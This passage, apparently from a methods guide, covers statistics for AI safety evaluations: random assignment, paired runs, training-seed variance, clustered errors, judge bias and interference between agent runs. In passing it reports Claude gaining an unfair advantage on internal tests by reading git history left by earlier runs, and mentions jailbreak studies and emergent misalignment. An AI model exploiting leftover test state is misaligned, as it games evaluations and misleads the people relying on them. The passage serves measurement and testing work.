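The developer can therefore safely assume monotonicity when she uses the urn likelihood, provided the fine-tuning raises no prompt's violation rate. She can suppose that each prompt's two runs share noise in such a way that the new model never violates the policy where the old one didn't. Because she sees only one of the two runs, this doesn't change the probability of the data. If she doubts that no rate rose, she can run each prompt many times with both models, a check that an ordinary experiment on people doesn't allow.

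Guardrails for agents are more likely to fail that check because they act in the middle of a task, and the agent may respond by doing something worse. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested guardrails in which a language model predicts the consequences of an agent's next action. In one version, the agent sees the prediction and may choose a different action. In the other, the guardrail blocks actions whose predicted consequences are risky, and the agent has to propose something else. The table gives safety scores out of 100 on a benchmark of digital office tasks.

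| Agent's model | No prediction | Agent sees prediction | Guardrail blocks risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 |

Two of the four agents scored 3.4 and 1.9 points lower on safety when shown the prediction. These drops are no bigger than the differences between runs that Bjarnason and colleagues found on a coding benchmark, so chance may explain part of them. But Qwen's score also fell when Zhao and colleagues used two other models to make the predictions, so chance is a less likely explanation for its drop.

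Blocking risky actions improved all four scores on the office tasks, but on simulated household tasks, the share that the GLM agent completed with confirmed safety fell from 28.3% to 21.2%.

An overall improvement can also hide harm in one category. In *RAIL Guard*, a guardrail that checked only the agent's text cut unsafe tool calls from 10.6% to 8.1% overall, but the rate in financial tasks rose from 4.5% to 6.5%. If those financial rates were the true ones, Kallus's lower bound implies that the guardrail made at least 2% of the financial runs worse. With 320 financial runs in each condition, though, a rise of two points could easily be due to chance.

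### Running every prompt in both arms

A developer can usually give the same prompt to both models, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and go without it. If the developer runs each prompt once in each arm, she observes every outcome and knows the effect in these runs exactly. She doesn't need random assignment to learn that effect, and a randomization-based likelihood has nothing left to estimate. For a filter on finished answers, she needs only one run per prompt, because she can score the same answer before and after filtering.

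She still doesn't know how the models would answer a second time, or how they would do on other prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* separates these two kinds of uncertainty. For models A and B, question x and sampling noise ε, the variance of the difference in scores is

Var(A − B) = Var_x[E_ε(A − B)] + E_x[Var_ε(A − B)].

The first term, question noise, measures how much the expected difference varies between questions. The second, answer noise, measures how much the difference varies when both models answer the same question again. Averaging K answers per question divides the answer noise by K but leaves the question noise unchanged. In the fine-tuning example, the question noise is 0.04 and the answer noise is 0.26, so averaging repeated answers reduces the total noise a lot.

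The next table gives the standard errors for several designs, in percentage points. The third row shows the best that shared noise could achieve.

| Design for 200 prompts | Total runs | Fresh answers, same prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run per prompt, in a random arm | 200 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| One run in each arm | 400 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| One run in each arm, with shared noise | 400 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
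| Ten runs in each arm | 4,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* reports similar gains on real benchmarks. In an unpaired comparison of two typical models on HumanEval, which has 164 coding questions, the difference in overall score has to be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per question reduces it to between 2 and 4.

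On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from answer noise. For two coding models trained from the same starting point, the ratio was about one sixth. In that case, averaging 36 answers per question would let an analyst detect effects about a quarter as large as those detectable with one answer per question.

The coding comparison is the closest to a safety test, because a developer testing a fine-tuning change also compares two versions of one model. But all these measurements come from tests of whether answers are correct. Larsen's models gave most harmful prompts the same label in all 20 settings, so answer noise may be smaller in refusal tests, in which case averaging would help less.

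Sampling both models with the same random numbers also reduces answer noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues call this coupled generation, and explain it with an evaluator who unknowingly compares two identical copies of a model. If the copies sample independently, they disagree on some prompts, and she may need many runs to conclude that they are equally good. If they share random numbers, their answers always match.

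For models that aren't identical, sharing noise leaves the expected difference unchanged but affects its variance:

Var(separate noise) = Var(shared noise) + 2 × Cov(shared noise),

where Cov is the covariance of the two models' scores. Sharing therefore helps when the models tend to succeed or fail together under the same noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that this happens for one-token answers if there are only two options, or if the models are similar enough. In their experiments, shared noise reduced the number of samples needed to reach the same conclusions by up to 75%. It takes no extra computation, since the evaluator only has to run both models with the same random seed, but the models must use the same set of tokens.

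*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* is less optimistic about fixing the seed, calling it brittle because it only works on the exact same model. The two views probably differ most on long answers. Once the models choose different tokens, the rest of the noise applies to different texts, and the answers can diverge. A developer who controls the sampler may as well share the noise, but she should still plan for repeated runs.

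Replaying noise also lets a developer ask what would have happened in one particular run if something had been changed. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) does this with student writing, by recording the noise behind a text, changing the target score in the prompt and regenerating the text with the same noise. Similarly, a developer could take a run that ended in a violation, add a safety instruction and replay the run. The result would depend on the sampler, though, because another sampler with the same token probabilities could produce a different text.

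### Where random assignment is still needed

Independent sampling can replace random assignment in Fisher's test. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) draw several answers to a prompt before and after a change, because two answers to the same prompt can differ even when nothing has changed. They then shuffle the before and after labels to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the one observed. If the change has no effect on the distribution of answers, every labelling is equally probable, so the test is valid without random assignment.

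That argument fails if something else changed between the two sets of answers. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports anecdotally that agents' pass rates fluctuate with the time of day, probably because traffic affects response times. In its experiments, the same Claude model scored 6 points higher on a coding benchmark with no limits on computing resources than with strict ones. A provider might also update the model halfway through the test.

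A developer who runs the old version in the afternoon and the new one overnight could mistake such a change for the effect of her intervention. She can avoid this by tossing a coin for each prompt to decide which version runs first. The unit is then a time slot, and the coin tosses give a valid randomization distribution no matter how the service drifts, as long as one run doesn't affect the next. Panossian's study of program formats randomized pairs of slots this way.

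Each run should also start in a fresh session with no memory of the others, because a model that sees both versions of a scenario in one session can adjust its second answer to be consistent with its first. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) treated separate model sessions as experimental subjects and randomly assigned them to conditions in three studies of legal judgment, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions.

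With live users, pairing is usually impossible. Someone who asks a chatbot for help has one conversation, and what they learn from it changes what they would ask next. The developer again sees only one of each user's two potential outcomes, so they have to assign users at random. The same goes for an agent task that changes its surroundings, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, unless the developer can restore everything to its original state.

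A fixed budget is another reason not to pair, since a developer may prefer to run more tasks once each than fewer tasks in both arms. On the office tasks, Zhao and colleagues' agents used about 135,000 tokens per task without predictions and 850,000 with the blocking guardrail. In the fine-tuning example, running 100 prompts in both arms gives the same standard error for new prompts, 5.5 points, as running 200 prompts once each. Pairing saves runs only when the prompts that are risky in one arm are also risky in the other, and here the new model has the same violation rate on every prompt.

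### One fine-tuned model is a single unit

A claim such as "this data makes models refuse more" is about all the models that a training method could produce. A checkpoint, the saved result of one training run, is only one of those models, so the unit for this claim is the training run. Testing one checkpoint on more prompts measures it more precisely but gives no information about what another run would produce, so it can't show how well the method works in general.

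Training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce noticeably different models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Some of that variation came from sampling the answers.

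*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Only 2 of 12 open models showed it consistently across seeds, so a researcher who trained each model once might have reached a different conclusion.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and found that the seed affected accuracy more than any change to the data or training recipe. Detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 training runs per arm, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. If those figures assume the usual 80% power, the standard deviation between seeds is about 5 points. With one training run per arm, the difference between arms would then have a standard error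 of about 7 points, however many prompts the developer used. All three models that differed only in their seed still reasoned entirely in Greek.

Some safety effects are clearly larger than this variation. *DACE* (2026) compared two safety-training methods with three seeds each. The average success rate of one set of jailbreaks differed by 12.8 points between the methods, while the standard deviations between seeds were 1.6 and 0.7. *DACE* treats the much smaller differences in harmless compliance and instruction following as seed noise.

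Even a difference of 12.8 points looks like weak evidence in a purely design-based analysis. There are only 20 ways to divide six training runs into two groups of three, so Fisher's one-sided p-value could not be below 0.05 even if the researchers had assigned the seeds at random. With one run per method, it could not be below 0.5. Assuming that scores are roughly normally distributed across seeds gives far stronger evidence from the same six runs. With so few runs, that assumption is probably worth making.

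The developer also has to decide how much the "method" includes. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 small base models, using two seeds for each. The base models came from 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining runs on each set. The data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse jailbreaks, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. A developer who repeats only the safety training can therefore support a claim about one base model, but needs several base models to support a broader claim.

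The results of red-teaming, in which testers search for attacks that work, may carry over even less well. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was still the most effective in 67% of comparisons after a change of safety-training seed, but in only 27% after a change of pretraining seed.

Few developers can afford to repeat the training many times. *SHARD* (2026) explains that retraining every model with several seeds was too expensive, so it generated five answers to each of 50 prompts from models trained once each. This measures how much the answers vary between samples, but *SHARD* acknowledges that it doesn't replace retraining. A developer who trains a model only once can still make a well-supported claim about the checkpoint she tested, which is the claim her users need if she ships that checkpoint.

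## Correlated outputs and assignment in groups

Runs of one model tend to fail together because they share the same weights and system prompt, the same automated judge (a second model that grades the answers) often scores them all, and many test prompts are variants of one another. Statisticians usually widen the error bars when outcomes are correlated. A developer doesn't need to do this if she assigned each run separately and wants to estimate the effect in these runs. She does need wider error bars if she assigned runs in groups, or if she wants to estimate the model's expected effect and some chance event affected many runs at once.

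### Correlation is harmless when the developer assigns each run separately

Let Y be the full table of potential outcomes, with two scores for every run, and let A be the assignment. The table can be random, with any correlations between its rows. The proof requires that the developer knows the probability of every possible assignment, that A is independent of Y, and that no run's score depends on which arms the other runs are in.

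Independence means that, for every assignment a and every table y,

P(A = a | Y = y) = P(A = a).

With the table fixed, a statistic T, such as the difference in means, depends only on the assignment. The probability that it equals t is therefore

P(T = t | Y = y) = the sum of P(A = a) over all assignments a that give T(a, y) = t.

The right-hand side contains only the fixed scores and the known assignment probabilities. Correlation describes how the scores would vary together if the developer generated many tables, but this calculation uses only the table she got. The randomization distribution is therefore exact no matter how the outcomes are correlated.

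Fisher's test keeps its guarantee for the same reason. If its false alarm rate is at most 5% for every possible table, its average rate over tables is also at most 5%, whatever process generated them. Huch and colleagues build their likelihood under the same two conditions on the assignment, and under the constant-effect model the assignment is the likelihood's only source of randomness. That model can still be wrong, and using the draw twice still distorts small tests, but correlated outcomes add no further error.

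Suppose the eight tasks in the first guardrail example were four pairs of near-copies, and both tasks in a pair always got the same score. Sometimes both copies of a dangerous task would be assigned to the control arm, making the guardrail look better than it is. The list of 70 allocations already includes those allocations, each with its correct probability of 1/70.

The second condition needs the most attention. If a scheduler sends runs to the guardrail arm whenever the service has little traffic, the assignment depends on something that may also affect the scores, and the proof fails.

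*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same conclusion about regression estimates. Clustered standard errors allow for correlation within groups, such as the residents of one state. If the goal is to estimate the average effect in a fixed population, whether to use them depends only on how researchers sampled the units and how treatment was assigned. Correlation between outcomes is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify clustering.

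Clustering as a precaution can make intervals too wide. In an earlier version of that paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) simulated a population of ten million people in 100 groups, with a treatment effect of +1 in half the groups and −1 in the rest. They sampled people at random and assigned treatment to each person separately. Over 10,000 samples, ordinary 95% intervals for the average effect were accurate, while the clustered ones were much too wide.

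### When the developer assigns whole prompts

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Cluster Randomization* defines cluster randomization as allocating treatments to groups but measuring outcomes on the individuals in them. Developers do this whenever they randomize a guardrail that is set for a whole server, user account or session.

Suppose a test has 100 prompts with ten runs each. The violation rate is 20%, so a single run's score has a variance of 0.16. The scores of two runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The developer assigns 50 prompts to each arm, keeping all ten runs of a prompt together.

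The variance of a prompt's average comes from adding up m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², then dividing by m²:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets, called the design effect, is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 here. An analyst who treats the 1,000 runs as separately assigned therefore understates the variance by a factor of 5.5. Her standard error is 2.5 percentage points when it should be 5.9, and her 95% intervals contain the true effect about 60% of the time.

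The same correlation has very different consequences under other assignments. The next table assumes that the intervention changes nothing.

| What the developer assigns | Standard error | Variance relative to separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Five of each prompt's ten runs to each arm | 1.8 points | 0.5 |
| Each run separately, 500 to each arm | 2.5 points | 1 |
| Whole prompts, 50 to each arm | 5.9 points | 5.5 |

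The correlation helps in the first design, because whatever a prompt's runs have in common cancels out when the developer compares the arms within that prompt. A developer who can switch the guardrail on and off between runs should therefore split each prompt's runs between the arms.

If she has already assigned whole prompts, the prompt is the unit. She averages each prompt's ten runs into one score and calculates the randomization distribution from the possible allocations of 100 prompts, instead of 1,000 runs. The methods for continuous scores then work as before. With very few groups, the result is valid but provides little evidence. For example, there are only six ways to assign four servers to two arms of two, so Fisher's one-sided p-value cannot be below 1/6.

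Groups can also resemble one another, for instance when many prompts come from one template. Barrios, Diamond and colleagues (2012), in *Clustering, Spatial Correlations and Randomization Inference*, prove that intervals that allow only for correlation within groups are still valid if the groups are equal in size and treatment is random across them.

Without random assignment, that protection disappears. Barrios and colleagues found that American men's earnings are correlated across state borders. For an indicator of states with a high minimum wage, the standard error was 0.080 when they allowed for correlation only within states, and 0.091 when they also allowed for it within larger regions. For an indicator of two blocks of neighbouring states, the full correction increased the standard error by almost 50%. A developer who tests the guardrail on the first half of a benchmark and the control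 on the second half has the same problem if the benchmark lists its tasks by topic.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated this correlation for two benchmarks. It was about 0.74 between mathematics problems made from the same template and 0.037 between coding tasks from the same software repository. Assigning whole templates of ten problems would multiply the variance by 7.7. Assigning whole repositories of 40 tasks would still multiply it by 2.4, because even a weak correlation increases the variance substantially when groups are large.

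Assignment can also be partly grouped, as when a random draw gives some servers a high probability of using the guardrail and others a low one. Abadie and colleagues illustrate the difference with census data on 2.6 million Americans. When they defined college attendance by state, clustered standard errors were about 26 times the ordinary ones. When they defined it by person, the ratio was still 23, even though attendance then varied a great deal within states. Their corrected standard error for the second case was 0.0035, compared with 0.0012 without clustering and 0.0269 with it. An analyst therefore can't choose between clustered and ordinary standard errors by the gap between them, and has to know how the assignment worked.

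### From these runs to the model's expected effect

So far the target has been the effect in the runs the developer did. She usually wants the expected effect, averaged over the answers the model might have given, and here some kinds of correlation do matter. Deeb and de Chaisemartin (2019), in *Clustering and External Validity in Randomized Controlled Trials*, study farmers whose decisions depend partly on the weather in their village. For an evaluation in which every run shares the same conditions, their model of run i in arm d becomes

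Yᵢ(d) = yᵢ(d) + εᵢ(d) + η(d).

Here yᵢ(d) is the run's expected score, εᵢ(d) is sampling noise that is independent between runs, and η(d) is a shock shared by every run in that arm. The noise and the shock both have mean zero.

Take the case with no shared shock first. The average effect in these runs differs from the expected effect by the average of εᵢ(1) − εᵢ(0). If v is the mean variance of that difference, the average has variance v/N, which the developer must add to Neyman's variance. But the noise also makes the individual effects more uneven. Their variance Sτ² is, on average, Sₑ² + v, where Sₑ² is the variance of the expected effects. The total variance is therefore, on average,

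S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − (Sₑ² + v)/N + v/N = S₁²/n₁ + S₀²/n₀ − Sₑ²/N.

The two v terms cancel, so dropping Sτ²/N from the formula, as analysts usually do, accounts exactly for the independent noise and overstates the variance by Sₑ²/N. In the earlier fine-tuning example, v is the answer noise and Sₑ² is the question noise.

Under monotonicity, the urn posterior describes only the runs in the test, because its variance is too small to cover the expected effect on the same prompts. When no run gets worse, each individual effect is either zero or one full improvement, so Sτ² is about τ(1 − τ), where τ is the share of runs that improve. The urn likelihood in effect subtracts τ(1 − τ)/N from the variance. For violation rates of 30% and 10% and 200 runs, this gives a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, whereas the correct value for the expected effect on the same prompts is 5.3. The sharper variance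 formula of Ding and Dasgupta subtracts the same quantity, so it has the same limitation.

The shared shock adds δ = η(1) − η(0) to every run's effect. Because this amount is the same for every run, it changes neither Sτ² nor the spread of scores within each arm. The variance formula therefore has no term for δ, and δ cannot be detected from a single experiment's data. The developer has to add the full variance of δ, without dividing it by N.

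Suppose the usual standard error is 0.02 and δ has a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard error for the expected effect is

√(0.02² + 0.03²) = 0.036.

Intervals based on the reported standard error of 0.02 would contain the expected effect about 72% of the time. With ten times as many runs, the reported standard error would fall to 0.006 but the true one only to 0.031, so coverage would drop to about 31%.

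A shock that moves both arms equally does not distort the comparison, because δ is then zero. For example, a slow day at the provider might lower every run's score by the same amount. But if the slow day also makes the guardrail time out, it changes the effect itself. Alternating between the arms exposes both to the slow day but doesn't ensure that it affects them equally.

The remedy is to spread the experiment over several occasions. If the developer splits the same runs over ten days, with an independent shock on each, the variance of δ falls to a tenth and the standard error falls from 0.036 to 0.022. She can also estimate the standard error by calculating the effect separately for each day and measuring how much the ten estimates vary. Deeb and de Chaisemartin prove that this clustered estimate of the variance is never too small on average.

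Deeb and de Chaisemartin would sometimes cluster standard errors even when researchers assigned treatment person by person, which appears to contradict the recommendation of Abadie and colleagues. The two recommendations differ because they concern different effects. Ordinary standard errors are right for the effect under the shocks that occurred, and clustered ones are right for the effect averaged over the shocks that could have occurred. Deeb and de Chaisemartin advise choosing the level of clustering before the experiment, so that researchers can't pick the version they like.

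Clustering standard errors can change a study's conclusion. In Deeb and de Chaisemartin's reanalysis of an Indian experiment on rainfall insurance in 37 villages, a visit from an insurance educator raised purchases by 11.5 percentage points. The standard error was 4.3 points without clustering and 8.9 with it, so the effect was no longer statistically significant. A large cash reward raised purchases by 39.4 points, and clustering increased the standard error only from 3.4 to 4.5.

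Clustering accounts only for the conditions that occurred during the experiment. In a study of farm investment in Ghana, the interval for the return, clustered by region, was −64% to 255%. Another team used 65 years of rainfall records to calculate how returns would vary with the weather, and got an interval of −1,105% to 1,509%. Similarly, a developer who tests a guardrail on ten quiet days learns little about how it performs during an outage.

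### The judge as a shared source of error

Spreading runs over ten days doesn't average out a shock from the judge if the same judge grades every run. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much judges contribute to uncertainty in AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four systems answered 36 prompts, which gave 141 answers after Messing dropped three refusals. Three judge models graded every answer as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the grading instructions and eight repetitions.

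About 94% of the grades were "safe", so most of the disagreement was about a few borderline answers. The next table breaks down the variance of the average safety score.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges' average grades | 43.8% |
| Differences between answers within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges disagreeing about particular answers | 16.7% |
| Judges reacting differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
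| Each remaining source | under 5% |

The three sources of variance that involve judges account for 73% of the total, and between 68% and 83% when Messing leaves out any one judge. These shares are rough because there are only three judges. In the applications to safety and political ideology, standard errors that ignored these sources were 53% to 70% too small.

Adding more items doesn't reduce this kind of error. Messing also used judge models to grade matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000. On the safety benchmark, three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running all the wordings and repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

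These figures describe the error in a system's average score, and much of that error cancels when a developer compares two arms. A judge who is equally strict with both versions has η(1) = η(0). The error that matters for an effect is a judge's tendency to treat the two versions differently. Messing's model leaves out this interaction between systems and judges, so a developer can't apply the 73% to an effect estimate.

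For pass-or-fail grades, a short calculation shows when judge error biases the effect. Suppose the true violation rate is p, and the judge flags a share s of violations and a share f of safe answers. The measured rate is then

f + (s − f) × p.

If s and f are the same in both arms, the measured effect is (s − f) times the true effect. For example, a judge that flags 90% of violations (s) and 5% of safe answers (f) turns a true reduction of 20 points into a measured reduction of 17. If the true effect is zero, the measured effect is also zero.

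If the judge's error rates differ between the arms, they can produce a false difference in measured violation rates. Suppose the true violation rate is 10% in both arms and the judge catches 90% of violations in each. The new version writes in a cautious tone, so the judge wrongly flags only 1% of its safe answers instead of 5%. The measured rates are then 13.5% for the old version and 9.9% for the new one, an apparent improvement of 3.6 percentage points. Random assignment does not prevent this error, because the randomization distribution is exact for the judge's grades, which the intervention really did change.

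Safety fine-tuning is especially likely to cause this problem, because it often changes a model's tone along with its behaviour. A judge that samples its verdicts can also break monotonicity, for example by flagging a filter's harmless refusal after passing the original answer.

Using several judges provides a partial check. If the developer calculates the effect separately for each judge and the estimates differ widely, at least some of the judges treat the versions differently. But judges can share a preference for cautious language, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

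Human labels provide a more direct correction. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes evalstats, a software package that uses human labels to adjust judge scores and requires at least 15 of them. To correct an effect, a developer should label a random sample of answers from each arm, without knowing which arm an answer came from, and estimate the judge's average error separately in each. If the judge and the human disagree on 10% of answers, a correction based on 100 labels per arm has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is larger than the 3.6-point bias in the example.

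### What evaluators use now

Few evaluators use randomization-based likelihoods. The common alternatives differ in the effect they estimate as well as in their assumptions.

| Method | What it is suited to | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Randomization-based likelihood with Neyman's shortened variance | Effect in these runs, or with fresh answers to the same prompts | Known assignment, no interference, enough units for the normal curve, no shared shock if the answers are fresh |
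| Clustered standard errors | Effect averaged over new groups or occasions, or the effect of grouped assignment | Many independent groups |
| Mixed model | Expected effect across prompts and groups | The chosen structure of correlations |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | Expected effect overall and by category | An outcome distribution, priors and a structure for the groups |
| Permutation within matched sets | Whether there is any effect | Labels are interchangeable within each set if there is none |

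Clustered standard errors require the fewest assumptions about the scores. The formula sums the products of deviations for every pair of runs in the same group, so the analyst doesn't have to specify how strong the correlation is. For repeated answers, the *evalci* library similarly resamples whole questions instead of single answers.

Both approaches need many groups. When Qiu concentrated 100 mathematics problems on ten templates, intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this coverage only to 85%. For 40 coding tasks from two repositories, resampling repositories gave 53% coverage. With one repository, coverage was zero because there was nothing to resample. For average scores, Qiu achieved at least 93% coverage by widening the ordinary intervals using a correlation estimated from earlier data. A developer with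 only two or three judges or test days needs similar outside information.

A mixed model estimates the correlation by giving each question and each group its own random shift in score. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that it matches the clustered formula when all pairs of questions in a group are equally correlated. In a comparison of six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects, a mixed model with a shift for each subject but not for each question gave a standard error of 0.0157 for the difference between two language models. Adding the question shifts reduced the standard error to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from a simple paired analysis.

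Those random shifts are the same for every model being compared, so they cancel out of the difference. The standard error therefore accounts for some questions being harder than others, but not for the intervention working better in some subjects than in others. To generalise to new subjects or judges, the analyst has to add a random effect of the intervention that varies by subject or judge. This random effect is the mixed-model counterpart of δ, and three judges provide very little information about its variance.

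The UK AI Security Institute uses Bayesian versions of these models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework and software for evaluations in which runs are grouped into tasks and tasks into domains. For pass-or-fail scores, the model gives each run a success probability whose logit (the logarithm of the odds) is a sum of effects for the system, the domain and other factors. The analyst sets a prior for each effect.

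The main attraction is partial pooling, which uses results from one domain to help estimate effects in others. Suppose a guardrail appears to cut violations by 30 points in a small set of financial tasks, with a standard error of 12. Across domains, its effects average 10 points, with a standard deviation of 6. The financial result gets a weight of 6²/(6² + 12²) = 0.2, so the pooled estimate is a reduction of 14 points. This estimate assumes that financial tasks resemble the others, and it is misleading if the guardrail works differently there.

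Luettgau and colleagues recommend the framework for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider t-tests unreliable. Fisher's test is also valid with so few runs and needs no priors, but it can't estimate effects by domain. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that, on an agent benchmark, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling groups. Any prior would produce some of that stability, so stability alone isn't evidence of accuracy.

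The outcome distribution also needs checking. *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, by Buran and Čadek, reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than a binomial distribution allows, especially for agents. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary, fitted much better on both a mathematics benchmark and an agent benchmark. An analyst who uses a plain binomial model for such data will report intervals that are too narrow, however she models the groups.

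Permutation within matched sets is the closest of these methods to a randomization test. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models job, loan and medical profiles that were identical except for a name suggesting one of six combinations of race and gender. If the name makes no difference, the six scores for a profile are interchangeable, so the analyst can shuffle the name labels within each profile to see what differences chance alone would produce. The profile can have any effect on the scores, as long as it affects all six equally.

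A test based on the gap between the highest and lowest score in each profile always gives a p-value of 1, because shuffling the labels doesn't change that gap. Morla and colleagues instead averaged each group's scores over all profiles and used the gap between the highest and lowest average. In four hiring comparisons, this test detected differences of only 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between repeated calls.

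Like the test by Rauba and colleagues, this one relies on noise being independent and identically distributed across calls rather than on random assignment. A developer should therefore still randomize the order of the runs within each set.

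## When one run changes another

The methods so far assume no interference, meaning that a run's score does not depend on which arms other runs are assigned to. Interference can make the difference in means far too small, far too large or wrong in sign. Fisher's test of no effect at all remains valid. But a posterior for the size of the effect can be badly wrong unless the developer changes the design or models how runs affect each other.

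Interference occurs when one run's score depends on another run's arm. Suppose agent A leaves an unsafe script in a shared folder and agent B runs it. If A had been in the arm with a guardrail that stopped it from writing the script, B would have scored differently. Scores can also be correlated without interference. If the same judge misreads both agents' logs, both may get bad scores, but moving A to the other arm would not change B's score.

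*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) calls the no-interference requirement by its usual name, SUTVA (the stable unit treatment value assumption). Under this assumption, run i's score is Yᵢ(aᵢ), where aᵢ is the run's own arm. Without it, the score is Yᵢ(a₁, …, a_N), and each run has a potential outcome for every possible allocation. Eight runs assigned by coin tosses would then have 256 potential outcomes each instead of two.

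### How AI runs affect each other

Some agents keep notes from one user's session and reuse them for the next user. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o agents that answered questions about hospital records or worked in a Slack workspace. For example, one user tells the agent that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent then uses that definition when another user means the calendar year. Harmless instructions like this changed the results of 57% to 71% of later runs, depending on the dataset.

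Yang and colleagues paired each instruction with tasks it was likely to spoil, so these rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice. When a model removed such conventions from the notes before saving them, the rate fell from 57% to 6% in the Slack workspace, but only from 71% to 33% on one of the hospital datasets. Leftover files can also let one run affect another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history (the record of changes to the code) from earlier runs.

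Agents also influence each other through messages. Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, held a coordinating agent's message fixed and varied only what the acting agent received. In teams of four, the acting agent broke the policy in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with a neutral message in the same format and 1.0% with no message. In other tasks, the message contained information that the acting agent needed to act safely, and receiving it raised safe completion by 74.2 percentage points. Zhu built the tasks to produce these two situations. The results show that a guardrail that changes one agent's messages could make that agent's unguarded teammates safer or less safe.

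Users can also carry effects between arms. If a developer assigns each conversation separately, a user whose request is refused by the guarded version may try again in a new conversation that is unguarded. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials with human participants, warns about control-group members who use the AI system anyway and about spillovers within teams or classes.

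Runs can also affect each other through the server, which processes several requests together in a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the hardware groups numbers when it adds them, which changes the rounding and sometimes the answer. A guardrail that ends many runs early could therefore change answers in the control arm by making the batches smaller.

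This effect is probably too small to matter in most safety tests. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) checked 63 apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Changing which other requests were in the batch had no detectable overall effect, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than 4.7 points. In a retest of 55 suspicious cases, 22 changed again on the standard server software, and none changed in a mode that makes the calculation independent of batch size.

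A model update halfway through a study is not interference if the provider updates both arms at once, for reasons unrelated to the assignment. But the estimate then averages over two models that may respond differently to the intervention. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave security agents a hint about the services they were exploring. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 95.4% of runs found a piece of information they needed, compared with 65.5% after a message without the hint. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the hint lowered that share.

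An update causes interference if the developer trains the new model on logs from both arms, because the treated runs then affect the model that the control runs use. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes this problem in recommendation systems, where it biases the difference in means.

### A guardrail that protects its neighbours

In an invented example, eight agents work in one shared folder. An agent without the guardrail commits two violations of its own and leaves one unsafe script in the folder. The other seven agents each run that script, and each run counts as one more violation. The guardrail prevents an agent's own two violations and stops it from writing the script, but doesn't check scripts already in the folder.

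| Agents with the guardrail | Violations per guarded agent | Violations per unguarded agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9 | – |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 8 | 0 | – | – |

Giving every agent the guardrail would prevent nine violations per agent, but a developer who gave it to four randomly chosen agents would see a difference of only one violation per agent between the arms. She would also be sure of that estimate, because the scores don't vary within either arm, so the estimated standard error is zero.

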